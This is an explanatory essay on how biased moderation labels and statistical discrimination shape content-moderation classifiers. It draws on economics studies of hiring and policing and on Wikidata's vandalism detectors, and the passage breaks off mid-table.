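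Kallus and Zhou also show that a model with accurate scores can still make more mistakes about some groups than others if a site checks its errors only on the cases that people selected. They used the New York police records to train a model that predicts who is carrying a weapon, and set a separate threshold for each racial group so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people police had stopped in each group. When they adjusted the data to match the city's population, the estimated rate was still 11% for innocent white people but rose to 14% for innocent Black people and 20% for innocent white Hispanic people. Similarly, a forum that equalises its error rates across groups among reported posts could still have unequal error rates among all posts.

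An unbiased measure of the outcome is the hardest condition to meet. A search either finds a weapon or doesn't, but rudeness is a matter of judgement. Singh and colleagues judged unsafe only 50.9% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude". Some of the disagreement comes from the missing context, and some from different ideas of what is rude. If the reviewers who check removals can see the account and share the moderators' dislike, their verdicts will be biased too. Disguised advertising is easier to verify because a forum can sometimes find out whether a link earns the poster a commission.

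Many moderation datasets do not measure the outcome. Wikipedia's reverts and the German newspapers' deletions, for example, are human decisions, so a classifier trained on them is more likely to inherit any bias in those decisions.

Appeals might seem to supply the missing check, but they will not correct the labels of newcomers who leave the forum instead.

### How wrong labels affect the score

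The effect of label bias on a score is simple to calculate. Let p be the true chance that a post with certain features breaks the rule. Let m be the miss rate, the share of violations that moderators leave up, and let f be the share of permitted posts that they remove.

A post can end up with a violation label in two ways. It may be a real violation that the moderators catch, which has a probability of p(1 − m), or an innocent post that they wrongly remove, which has a probability of (1 − p)f. A model that predicts the labels well will therefore learn the score

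p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this formula for the general case in which both error rates can vary between items.

Suppose 5% of posts break the rule whether the account is new or old, and moderators catch every violation. They wrongly remove 2% of innocent posts from old accounts and 20% of those from new ones. Of 1,000 posts from old accounts, they correctly remove 50 and wrongly remove 19, so the average score is 6.9%. Of 1,000 from new accounts, they correctly remove 50 and wrongly remove 190, so the average score is 24%.

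Rambachan and colleagues divide any gap between two groups' average predictions into differences in base rates, errors in measuring the outcome, and errors in fitting the model. The base rates are the same here and the model fits the labels perfectly, so the whole gap of 17.1 percentage points comes from measurement error.

If the moderators' error rates are the same for every kind of post, the formula also gives the scores for posts that are more or less suspicious than average.

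| True chance of a violation | Score, old account | Score, new account | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 24% | 17.1 |
| 50% | 51% | 60% | 9 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gap is largest for plainly innocent posts. Accurate inference of the kind Phelps described would produce almost no gap there, because strong evidence of innocence brings both groups' scores close to zero. That evidence can't remove a penalty that comes from moderators deleting innocent posts regardless of their content.

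This contrast depends on the assumption that moderators are equally likely to wrongly remove any innocent post. That assumption would be reasonable if they deleted everything an account had posted, even a message thanking someone for advice, once they suspected it of belonging to a shop. But moderators who merely use a lower threshold for removing newcomers' posts will leave plainly innocent ones alone, and their bias will show up in the scores of doubtful posts. A penalty on plainly innocent content therefore points to label bias, but the lack of one does not prove that the labels are unbiased.

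The effect on removals also depends on the threshold. With the error rates above and a threshold of 0.8, a newcomer's post is removed if its true chance of being a violation is at least 75%, compared with about 80% for an old member's post. At 0.985, the setting on the Turkish Wikipedia, the figures would be 98.1% and 98.5%. The gap is much wider at low thresholds. If the forum sent every post with a score above 0.15 to a review queue, all newcomers' posts would be reviewed, while an old member's post would be reviewed only if its true chance of being a violation was at least about 13%.

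Moderators can favour old members through a higher miss rate. If they overlook half of the violations from old accounts, the average score for those accounts falls from 6.9% to 4.4%. Even a blatant advertisement from an old account would score only 50%, because moderators removed only half of the similar ones from old accounts.

Biased labels can also lead a classifier to treat a fact about the user as a sign of higher risk when it is a sign of lower risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is less likely to offend again but may be more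 likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests will then make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending.

A forum could make the same mistake. Suppose a newcomer and an old member have each lost three posts, and the moderators watch newcomers much more closely. The newcomer has probably broken the rules less often, but is more likely to lose another post. A model that predicts removals will give the newcomer the higher score.

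Biased labels can even mislead developers who are trying to treat groups equally. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, constructed an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. They required a classifier to find the same share of positive cases in both groups. According to the labels, it found half in each, but it had actually found half of the true positive cases in the first group and two-thirds in the second.

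### When the classifier cannot see the group

Leaving account age out of the features may not prevent any of this. If the remaining features reveal exactly which accounts are new, the classifier will learn the same scores as before. Rambachan and Roth point out that this applies to bias reversal as well as bias inheritance, so a model that can infer the group does not always harm it.

Usually the other features only partly predict which group a poster belongs to. Suppose the forum's classifier isn't given account age but is given whether a post opens with a greeting, as 90% of newcomers' posts and 10% of old members' posts do. The forum gets equal numbers of posts from each group, with the same labels as before, and greetings have no effect on the moderators' mistakes. The classifier will learn a score of 22.3% for posts with a greeting and 8.6% for posts without one. The gap between the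 groups' average scores shrinks from 17.1 points to 10.9, but old members who write greetings now get the higher score, and newcomers who skip them avoid most of the penalty.

When features only partly reveal a poster's group, more bias against one group can do more harm to the other. If moderators removed more posts without a greeting because they disliked newcomers, the classifier would score all such posts higher, and most of those come from old members.

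Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much bias a model can pick up from text. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by the same average amount, and trained models to predict the altered scores. The models used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and did not have gender as a feature.

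The embeddings still contained almost complete information about gender, so a model given a random man and a random woman could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. Isley and colleagues then used language models to change names, pronouns and other signs of gender in the applications. Switching these from female to male raised a model's estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average, so the models passed on about 91% of the bias in the labels. When the added advantage for men was largest, almost no women were among the top 20% of applicants.

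Replacing the signs of gender with neutral words helped only somewhat, because gender also affected less obvious features of the text. A model could still tell the man from the woman 81.2% of the time. Dialect and writing style could reveal a forum member's group in the same way.

The models also treated men and women differently when the labels had no added bias. They scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version, on a scale from 4 to 20. This is probably because the embeddings left out some gender-related facts that mattered for admission, and the models used gender as a substitute. Models with more information showed almost no such difference. The employer in Phelps's model uses group membership in the same way when a test provides too little information about an applicant. A classifier can therefore learn to penalise a proxy from unbiased labels,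 and the penalty alone does not show that the moderators were prejudiced.

### Can inconsistent decisions help?

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that a model can correct human bias if the human decisions it learns from were inconsistent enough. In the paper's theoretical model, a recruiter prefers the weaker of two types of candidate but sometimes picks the stronger type because of a random influence, such as the weather or a sports result. Those exceptions act as small experiments that show how well the stronger candidates do, which a perfectly consistent recruiter would never find out.

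The forum's moderators could face a similar choice if they had time to check only one of two reported posts, one from an old member and one from a newcomer. Suppose reports about old members are correct 80% of the time and reports about newcomers 40%, but the moderators would rather investigate newcomers. Out of 100 such pairs, they check the old member's post 20 times and find 16 violations. They check the newcomer's post 80 times and find 32.

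A classifier trained on confirmed violations, with unchecked posts counted as clean, will score old members' posts at 16% and newcomers' at 32%. If the forum always checks the post with the higher score, it will always check the newcomer's and find 40 violations in 100 pairs. The moderators found 48, so the classifier does worse than they did, because it removes their occasional good choices of an old member's post.

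If the moderators had been less consistent and checked the old member's post in 40 of the 100 pairs, they would have found 32 violations there and 24 among newcomers, for a total of 56. The classifier would then always choose the old member's post and find 80. This happens only if the moderators picked the old member's post more than a third of the time. If reports about newcomers were correct only 10% of the time, the threshold would fall to one in nine, because the difference between the two groups would be larger.

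Even then, the scores understate the difference between the groups. Reports about old members are twice as likely to be correct, but their score is only a third higher (32% versus 24%). Cowgill showed that the bias disappears completely only if people choose at random.

This fits Rambachan and Roth's finding that models trained on confirmed cases inherit bias. If the moderators disliked newcomers more, they would check fewer posts by long-standing members, and the classifier's scores would shift further against newcomers. But the classifier can still make better choices than the moderators, as long as its scores still rank posts in the right order.

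Cowgill's argument requires the inconsistency to be random. If moderators check an old member's post only when it looks especially bad, the results will exaggerate how often old members break the rules. A forum could get closer to random variation by assigning reports to moderators at random, since some will be less biased than others. It would also have to check whether each post broke a rule. If the label is just the moderator's decision, inconsistency will make individual labels less predictable without correcting the average penalty for newcomers.

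Developers may also overlook the datasets that could help most, those with inconsistent decisions. Such decisions are hard to predict, so a classifier trained on them will look inaccurate when developers compare its predictions with past decisions. In Cowgill's model, a perfectly consistent and biased recruiter produces data that a classifier can fit very well, and that classifier will copy the bias exactly.

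Randomness can protect newcomers in another way if moderators make the final decision. Khan (2023), in *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?*, studied biased people who use an unbiased but imprecise score. Suppose a newcomer's post has a 60% chance of being an advertisement, and moderators remove newcomers' posts with scores above 0.5 and everyone else's above 0.8. An imprecise classifier will sometimes give the post a score of 0.4, so the moderators will leave it up. A more precise classifier will nearly always give it about 0.6, so they will remove it more often. Newcomers with less suspicious posts may benefit from precision, so the total effect can help or hurt newcomers. But for posts whose actual chance of being an advertisement is between the two thresholds, better predictions make the double standard more effective.

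## How can accurate inference be told apart from prejudice?

Finding that a site's filter penalises newcomers doesn't explain why it does so. Economists have looked for the causes of unequal treatment by changing only a person's apparent identity, following decisions as evidence about the person builds up, checking whether decisions turned out to be right, and comparing decision-makers' beliefs with the facts. Developers can adapt all of these methods to a classifier. Some become easier, because a classifier can score the same post repeatedly with different account details, and its score is an explicit estimate of a kind that employers rarely write down.

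### Changing only the apparent identity

Employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, so two workers who look alike in survey data may have looked very different at the interview. Some researchers tried to solve this by sending matched pairs of actors to apply for jobs. But the actors in a pair were never quite identical, and they knew what the study was about, which could have changed how they behaved.

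For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most employers got two stronger and two weaker résumés. One stronger and one weaker résumé had a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two had a name common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. The researchers took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any, such as Jerome, that people in a Chicago survey did not reliably link to the expected group.

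Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did. Because researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference.

The experiment does not show whether employers disliked Black applicants or expected them, rightly or wrongly, to be less productive. A stronger résumé raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names but by less for Black names, which fits Aigner and Cain's case of a noisier signal, where employers give good evidence less weight. But the racial gap was much the same across occupations and industries, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing models poorly explained the findings as a whole.

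To tell inference from dislike, researchers need a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour. List (2004), in *The Nature and Extent of Discrimination in the Marketplace*, studied more than 1,100 people in the sports card market, where minority traders received worse first and final offers. Dealers might have made these offers out of dislike or because they were guessing what the other person would accept. List therefore added other experiments, including dictator games, in which one person decides how much money to give another. The recipient can't bargain, so a guess about what they would accept gives no reason to be less generous to one group. List concluded that the worse offers came from statistical discrimination rather than dislike.

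Developers can run the résumé experiment on a classifier by scoring a post, changing the account details and scoring it again. An employer might reject one of two identical applicants by chance, but if a classifier always gives the same input the same score, one pair of scores shows whether the change affected that post's score. Developers can then repeat the test on thousands of posts.

The new details have to make sense together. Few real Wikipedia accounts are three weeks old and belong to several user groups, so the revert-risk model's score for one might mean little. Replacing all the facts about the user with those of a real newcomer avoids this problem. If the cue is dialect, developers have to rewrite the post, and the two versions may differ in meaning or tone. Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a similar difficulty. They signalled race through names rather than membership of a minority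 organisation, because employers might infer more than race from membership.

If changing the account gets a post removed but leaves its score the same, the site has set different thresholds for the two kinds of account. If the score changes too, the pattern across posts can help explain why. In the earlier example, advertisements make up 10% of posts from new accounts and 1% of posts from old ones. If a filter makes accurate inferences and the content evidence is equally informative for both groups, changing the account from old to new multiplies the filter's estimated odds that the post is an advertisement by 11, whatever the post contains.

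Biased labels can produce a different pattern. In the earlier example, moderators wrongly remove 20% of newcomers' innocent posts and 2% of old members'. A filter trained on those decisions gives a newcomer's plainly innocent post about 12 times the odds of breaking the rule that it gives the same post from an old member. For a post with an even chance of breaking the rule, the ratio is only 1.4.

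However, a filter that wrongly assumes a 10% base rate for newcomers will also multiply the odds by 11 for every post. Swapping the account details can't show whether 11 is the right number. That requires measuring how often each group breaks the rule.

### Following decisions as evidence builds up

An employer who uses group membership only as a substitute for missing information should rely on it less after watching someone work. In the earlier example, the groups had average skills of 60 and 50. A better test shrinks the gap between the estimates for two equally skilled workers, one from each group, from 5 points to 2, and complete information eliminates the gap.

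The gap between the groups' average pay, however, stays at 10 throughout, because new evidence confirms an accurate belief about the average. To see the fading, researchers must compare equally skilled workers from different groups, which requires information about the workers that employers lacked when they hired them.

*Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) analyzes data on 2,976 young American men who had taken the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a test of general ability. Employers could see the men's schooling but usually not their test results. If employers used schooling to guess at ability, then as they learned more about the men, pay should have depended less on schooling and more on whatever the test measured.

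Pay did change in this way. When the men started work, a test score one standard deviation higher made almost no difference to pay, but after ten years it was associated with about 7% higher pay. The gain from an extra year of schooling fell from about 9% to 6%. If more able workers receive more training, that would also make test scores matter more over time. But it does not easily explain the fall in the value of schooling, because better-educated workers usually get more training too.

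For race, by contrast, Altonji and Pierret estimated that the pay gap between Black and white men with the same test scores was close to zero at the start of their careers, although this estimate was imprecise, and that Black men earned about 12% less after ten years. If employers had used race as evidence about ability, the gap should have been largest at the start. Altonji and Pierret concluded that statistical discrimination by race played a fairly small part in the pay gap.

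That conclusion covers only pay, because the study did not examine who got hired. Altonji and Pierret also noted that a widening gap could reflect dislike that matters more in senior jobs, or unequal access to mentors and training. *Three Essays on Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2013), a doctoral thesis, used data from the same survey but allowed that a worker's current employer might learn more about them than other firms do. It found that employers did discriminate statistically by race among workers with only a high school education.

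A lasting gap doesn't prove dislike either. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn from good news about workers but grows if they learn from bad news. A forum's filter could prevent learning altogether if it removes newcomers' posts before anyone reads them, because honest newcomers then can't build a record.

#### The mathematics forum experiment

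In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) tested how evidence changes judgements on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote on each other's posts. The votes add up to a reputation score that appears beside each user's name.

The researchers opened 280 accounts, half with male names and half with female names. They left half of the accounts new. On the others, assistants posted material until each account had a reputation of at least 100, which put it in the top quarter of the site. The researchers then randomly reassigned the names on these advanced accounts, because accounts with female names might have needed better posts to reach the same reputation, which would have given the two groups different histories. Finally, they wrote 280 original mathematics questions and assigned them to the accounts at random.

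| Type of post | Average reputation gained, female name | Average reputation gained, male name |
|---|---|---|
| Question, new account | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Question, advanced account | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Answer, new account | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Women's questions did worse on new accounts and better on advanced ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The answers came from a separate set of 140 new accounts, and the difference there was not statistically significant.

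According to Bohren and colleagues, dislike does not explain these results well. Voters who disliked rewarding women should have penalised women's answers too, and should have kept penalising their questions even after the women had earned a good reputation. Accurate beliefs could explain why the penalty was smaller for answers, since judging the value of a question is more subjective than judging whether a mathematical answer is right. Accurate beliefs could also make the penalty shrink as reputation grew, but in the researchers' model they could not turn the penalty into an advantage if everyone knew that everyone else's beliefs were accurate too.

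False beliefs about a group can lead other people to favor that group. Suppose some voters on a forum underrate women and others know it. The second group will infer that a woman with a reputation of 100 wrote better posts than a man with the same reputation, so they will rate her next question more highly than his. She may still be worse off overall, because women earn less reputation than men for equally good posts and the later advantage doesn't make up for that.

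The reversal could also have occurred if weaker female users left the site faster than weaker male users. A woman with a long record would then probably be more able than a man with a similar one, so even voters with accurate beliefs would favor her. But Bohren and colleagues found no such difference between men and women with similar records among 315,792 users. Voters might also have hidden their dislike of women when judging answers, where unfairness is easier to notice, but votes on the site are anonymous. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the experiment was fairly small, with about 70 questions for each combination of gender and reputation.

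#### Adding to a user's record

The equivalent test for a classifier is whether the penalty for an identity proxy shrinks as the user's record grows. Location is a better proxy for this test than account age, because an account also gets older as its record grows.

Suppose that 20% of new accounts from one country and 5% from another belong to advertisers, and that half of an advertiser's posts are harmless. After careful reviewers find five of an account's posts harmless, the chance that it belongs to an advertiser falls to 0.8% for the first country and 0.2% for the second. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than one. If a classifier has access to that record but still gives very different scores to ordinary posts from the two countries, accurate inference is unlikely to explain the difference.

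Unlike an employer, a classifier can't consider a user's record if its developers left it out of the features. A penalty that never fades may therefore only mean that the classifier has no information about the user's past behavior. If the record consists of moderators' decisions, it also reflects their bias. When moderators are harsher on members from one country, a member from that country who has had few posts removed has met a higher standard than someone from elsewhere with the same record, as the women with high reputations seemed to have done.

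### Checking whether the decisions were right

Becker suggested looking at how decisions turn out, which economists call an outcome test. If banks demand more from Black applicants than from white ones, Black borrowers should repay their loans more often than white borrowers. For searches and removals, the pattern is reversed, so officers who search one group on weaker evidence should find contraband less often in that group.

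In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999) applied the idea to 1,590 car searches on the I-95 highway in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the drivers searched were African American, although an earlier study found that African Americans made up only 18% of motorists on the road. That difference alone does not show prejudice, because officers react to things that are not in the records, such as nervous behaviour.

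In the researchers' model, officers search a driver if the chance of finding drugs is high enough to justify the search, and prejudiced officers accept a lower chance for one group. Drivers know roughly how likely they are to be searched. If one type of driver carried drugs more often than others, unprejudiced officers would search that type more, and those drivers would carry drugs less, until searches of every type were equally likely to succeed. Unprejudiced officers may therefore search one group more often, but they will find drugs at the same rate in each group.

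Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in search rates between Black and white drivers was consistent with unprejudiced officers trying to find as many drugs as possible. Officers found drugs in only 11% of 97 searches of Hispanic drivers, which by the same reasoning points to prejudice against them.

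The conclusion depends heavily on how the model assumes drivers and officers behave. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala changed the model to account for the many potential offenders police never see. With that change, the Maryland data were consistent with either prejudice against African American men or no prejudice.

#### Infra-marginality

If people do not adjust their behaviour so neatly, outcome tests have a more general problem, called infra-marginality. A double standard affects the cases closest to the threshold, but the test averages over every case beyond it, so the result also depends on how many cases are far beyond the threshold.

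Suppose the photography forum accurately estimates each post's chance of being an advertisement and removes every post with a chance of at least 50%, whoever wrote it. Of the newcomers' removed posts, 100 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 60% chance, so 150 of the 200 are advertisements. Of the old members' removed posts, 20 have a 90% chance and 100 have a 60% chance, so 78 of the 120 are advertisements. Removals are correct 75% of the time for newcomers and 65% of the time for old members. An outcome test would suggest that the forum is biased against old members, although it applies the same threshold to both groups.

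The test can also miss real bias. Suppose each group has another 100 posts, each with a 40% chance of being an advertisement, and the forum starts removing these too, but only when newcomers write them.

| Group and threshold | Posts removed | Advertisements among them | Share of removals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old members, 50% | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| Newcomers, 50% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
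| Newcomers, 40% | 300 | 190 | 63% |

With the lower threshold for newcomers, the two groups' success rates are almost equal, and the forum looks fair.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed a method that estimates each group's threshold together with its spread of risks. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. However, their method's estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions that cannot be verified from the data.

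A simpler solution is to compare both how often officers search each group and how often those searches find something. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a test that indicates discrimination only if officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often. The paper proves that this conclusion is correct under one main condition, which is that as risk rises, one group's share of the people at that level of risk either never falls or never rises.

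The forum example meets this condition if each group has 1,000 posts and the remaining posts all carry the same low risk. With a common threshold of 50%, the forum removes 20% of newcomers' posts and 12% of old members', and it is right more often about newcomers. The two measures point in opposite directions, so the test is correctly inconclusive. With the lower threshold for newcomers, the forum removes 30% of their posts and is right slightly less often than for old members. Both measures now point to bias against newcomers, although a real forum would need a lot of data to be confident about a difference of two percentage points.

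Gaebler and Goel used the test on 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies required less evidence to search white people than to search Black people, which would contradict much of the earlier research on policing.

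The condition can fail if one group is much easier to judge than the other. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but it can tell good risks from bad ones more easily in one group. It lends to 38% of that group, and 67% of those borrowers repay. It lends to 50% of the other group, and 62% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the first group. A forum could get a similarly wrong result by comparing a dialect its moderators know well with one they barely understand.

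The test is also inconclusive more often when base rates differ widely, as they may for new and old accounts. Even a correct finding that thresholds differ does not prove that officers dislike a group, because officers who overestimate a group's risk will also search its members on weaker evidence.

#### Looking at the threshold

Researchers could avoid the problem of infra-marginality by looking only at the cases that just met the standard. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, define bias as unequal productivity across groups "at the margin". Marginal cases are hard to identify in hiring, but a classifier's developers can easily find the posts that scored just above the removal threshold for each group and have reviewers check them. In the forum example with a common threshold, the least suspicious posts removed from each group have a 60% chance of being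 advertisements, so this check would correctly find no bias.

The reviewers have to measure the right thing. Cowgill and Tucker mention a health algorithm built to predict the cost of patients' care instead of their health, which led to racial disparities. A forum would make a similar mistake if it checked its removals against the moderators' decisions.

Comparing the share of each group's removals that are overturned on appeal is also a flawed test. A restored post was presumably removed wrongly, but the comparison has the same infra-marginality problem and also depends on who appeals. In the example with a common threshold, the forum wrongly removes 50 posts from newcomers and 42 from old members. Suppose that 10% of the wronged newcomers and 50% of the wronged old members appeal, and that every justified appeal succeeds. The forum restores 5 of the newcomers' 200 removed posts and 21 of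 the old members' 120. Only 2.5% of the newcomers' removals will appear to be wrong, when the true figure is 25%.

It is better to review a random sample of removed posts, whether or not anyone appealed, than to count successes per appeal, because the success rate also depends on how many rule-breakers appeal. It is also better to hide the accounts from the reviewers.

For some rules, such as a ban on rudeness, nobody can establish the right answer with much confidence, but disagreements between moderators may still help reveal unequal treatment. Deb and Renou (2021) give an example of two employers who see the same applications. One invites a certain man and rejects a certain woman, while the other does the opposite. If both employers draw the same conclusions from the applications, at least one of them holds men and women to different standards. Otherwise, the less demanding employer would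 invite everyone the other invites.

A forum could look for the same pattern by giving two moderators the same posts before using their decisions as labels. It would need many posts, since a moderator might have misread any one of them. The method also assumes that the moderators agree on how likely each post is to break the rule. If one of them has a false belief about newcomers, the same pattern can appear even if neither moderator dislikes newcomers.

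### Comparing beliefs with the truth

The economists Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag, Alex Imas and Devin Pope recommend measuring beliefs directly, because false beliefs and dislike can lead to the same choices. In the earlier example of three equally strict forums, asking the moderators what percentage of newcomers' posts are advertisements would distinguish accurate inference, false belief and dislike. Moderators who infer accurately and moderators with a false belief would both say 10%, but only the first group would be right. Moderators who dislike newcomers would correctly say 1%.

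People can be wrong about standards as well as about other people. Bohren and colleagues cite a 1993 survey by Kravitz and Platania in which most respondents wrongly thought that all organisations had to practise affirmative action, and greatly overestimated how much it lowered standards. An employer who believes that standards were lowered may discount a minority applicant's degree, even if the applicant met the same standard as everyone else.

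People may not report their beliefs honestly, especially if a high estimate would justify what they have already done. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for accurate answers. Beliefs that come from dislike are harder to deal with. Altonji and Pierret suggested that prejudiced employers may be especially unlikely to form accurate beliefs about the groups they dislike. Similarly, a moderator who finds newcomers tiresome may remember their advertisements better than their honest posts, and it's then not clear whether to attribute the moderator's decisions to dislike or to inaccurate beliefs.

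A classifier's scores take the place of stated beliefs, and it has no reason to misreport them. The remaining task is to find the truth. A forum can do this through blind relabelling:

1. Draw a random sample of posts from new and old accounts at each level of score, including posts that stayed up.
2. Hide each writer's name, account age and record, but keep the surrounding conversation.
3. Ask at least two reviewers to judge each post.
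4. Compare the share of posts that break the rule with the classifier's scores, and the reviewers' answers with the original labels.

Suppose the classifier scores a set of newcomers' posts at 0.85. The inference is accurate on average if the reviewers find that about 85% are advertisements, and wrong if they find 40%. Comparing the reviewers' findings with the original labels then helps to show whether the moderators caused the error. It also estimates how often the moderators missed violations and removed innocent posts in each group, which are the two error rates in the earlier formula for label bias.

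A few dozen posts are enough to tell 85% from 40%, but smaller differences take many more posts to detect. The forum would need about 1,100 posts from each group to have a good chance of distinguishing 80% from 75%. It also has to sample posts with low scores, because these may include violations that moderators missed.

Blind reviewers can still infer something about the writer from spelling, greetings and dialect. They may also share the moderators' idea of what is rude. If they find one dialect more aggressive than another, their labels will make the classifier's mistakes look correct.

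A classifier can discriminate even when its scores are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could deny loans to minority applicants by judging everyone on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its estimates could be right on average for both groups in each neighbourhood, but it would still refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. A forum could do the same by scoring newcomers on account age when it could easily check whether their links earned a commission.

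If the labels are biased, the forum may want to know whether its moderators dislike newcomers or are mistaken about them. It could adapt the résumé experiment by showing moderators the same posts with randomly assigned account ages. If they remove more posts when the account looks new, the forum could tell them the true base rates and repeat the test with fresh posts. In the earlier false-belief example, moderators who were only mistaken should now require a likelihood ratio of 396 for newcomers' posts too. If they accept the true base rates but still remove newcomers' posts at a ratio of 36, a false belief about base rates can no longer explain the difference in treatment.

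## What do Wikidata's vandalism detectors show?

On Wikidata, researchers have measured how often each of two groups of editors vandalises, how often reviewers undo harmless edits, and how differently the classifiers score the two groups. Anyone can edit the database, and search engines and voice assistants draw on it. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, note that after a vandal changed the entry for Bulgaria in 2017, iPhones gave the pop song "Despacito" as the country's national anthem.

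The most detailed measurements come from Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata*. They used about 7 million edits from April 2013 to June 2016, each of which changed a link between two items, such as a person and an occupation. They labelled an edit as vandalism if a reviewer had undone it with "rollback", an anti-vandalism tool available only to administrators and a few other trusted users.

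By that measure, 0.3% of the edits were vandalism. In the data used to develop detectors, the rate was 9.00% for anonymous editors, who were not logged in, and 0.03% for registered editors.

### Scores for harmless edits

Heindorf and colleagues compared several detectors, including the Wikidata Vandalism Detector (WDVD), a leading research model, and ORES, which the Wikimedia Foundation was using on the site. Both had features showing whether the editor was registered. WDVD also counted the editor's past edits and looked up the country and city of anonymous editors from their IP addresses.

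Among edits that nobody had rolled back, WDVD gave anonymous editors an average score of 0.1215 and registered editors about 0.0004, a ratio of 310.7 to 1. Under ORES, the ratio was 133.1 to 1.

The ratios are large partly because the scores for registered editors are close to zero. A score of 0.12 is low, and a bot that reverted only edits scoring above 0.985 would not revert a typical harmless anonymous edit. But reviewers also use the scores to decide which edits to check first, and for that purpose an edit's rank matters more than its score.

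New editors faced a similar gap. Under WDVD, harmless edits made within an hour of an editor's first edit scored 172.7 times as high as other harmless edits. For harmless edits made within a week of the first, the ratio was 118.8.

In a few cases, an anonymous editor and a registered editor added the same fact. In one, both recorded that the German politician Guido Westerwelle died in Cologne. WDVD scored the anonymous edit at 0.0908 and the registered one at 0.0001, a ratio of about 900. In another, both recorded that Alejandro Cuello was an actor, and the scores were 0.2912 for the anonymous edit and 0.0149 for the registered one, a ratio of about 20.

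These pairs are less controlled than a test that changes only the account details. The edits were made at different times, so the item's recent history may have differed, and the registered editors had records of their own. But the edits had identical content, so content can't explain the gaps.

The labelled vandalism rate was 300 times as high for anonymous editors as for registered ones, so a detector trained on those labels with registration status as its only input would score every anonymous edit 300 times as high as a registered one. The ratio near 300 in WDVD's scores could therefore accurately reflect the labels. How well the scores reflected actual vandalism depends on whether the reviewers had used rollback correctly.

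### How ORES came to depend on the editor's status

Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, who developed ORES for Wikidata, described its design in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (2017). Its content features counted changes to an item's names, descriptions, statements and links. They also detected changes that vandals often make, such as to a person's gender, date of birth or sports team. Six more features described the editor: whether the editor was anonymous, a bot, an administrator or a member of one of two other groups of trusted users, and how old the account was.

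The labels also depended on the editor's status. Sarabadani and colleagues took about 500,000 edits from 2015 and counted an edit as vandalism only if someone had reverted it and the editor was not a trusted user. They made an exception for trusted users because, when they reviewed 100 reverted edits by these users, 93 were good, 7 were honest mistakes and none was vandalism. Of 100 ordinary reverted edits by other users, 68 were vandalism.

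But trusted users had made about 92% of the edits, and under this rule none of those could count as vandalism. The model's inputs also identified trusted users, so it could learn the rule. Sarabadani and colleagues acknowledged this risk.

PR-AUC, the measure of accuracy used here, is roughly the average share of flagged edits that are vandalism as the threshold for flagging is lowered to catch more of it. The model scored 0.403 with all its features and 0.014 without the features about the editor. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the labels depend on which editors are trusted and the model no longer had that information.

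The model was still useful to patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits. In a separate sample of 10,000 edits, Sarabadani and colleagues found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 highest-scoring edits. They checked only some of the lower-scoring edits, so they may have missed others. They also wrote that the model was "strongly weighted against edits by anonymous and new contributors", whatever the quality of the edits, and that this was probably unfair.

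### Did reviewers wrongly undo more anonymous edits?

To test the reviewers, Heindorf and colleagues used random samples of 1,000 edits that reviewers had rolled back and 1,000 that they had not, both from an older collection. An annotator judged each edit without knowing whether the editor was registered, and found 1,103 of the 2,000 harmless.

| Editor | Harmless edits in the sample | Wrongly rolled back | Left alone |
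|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 126 | 103 | 23 |
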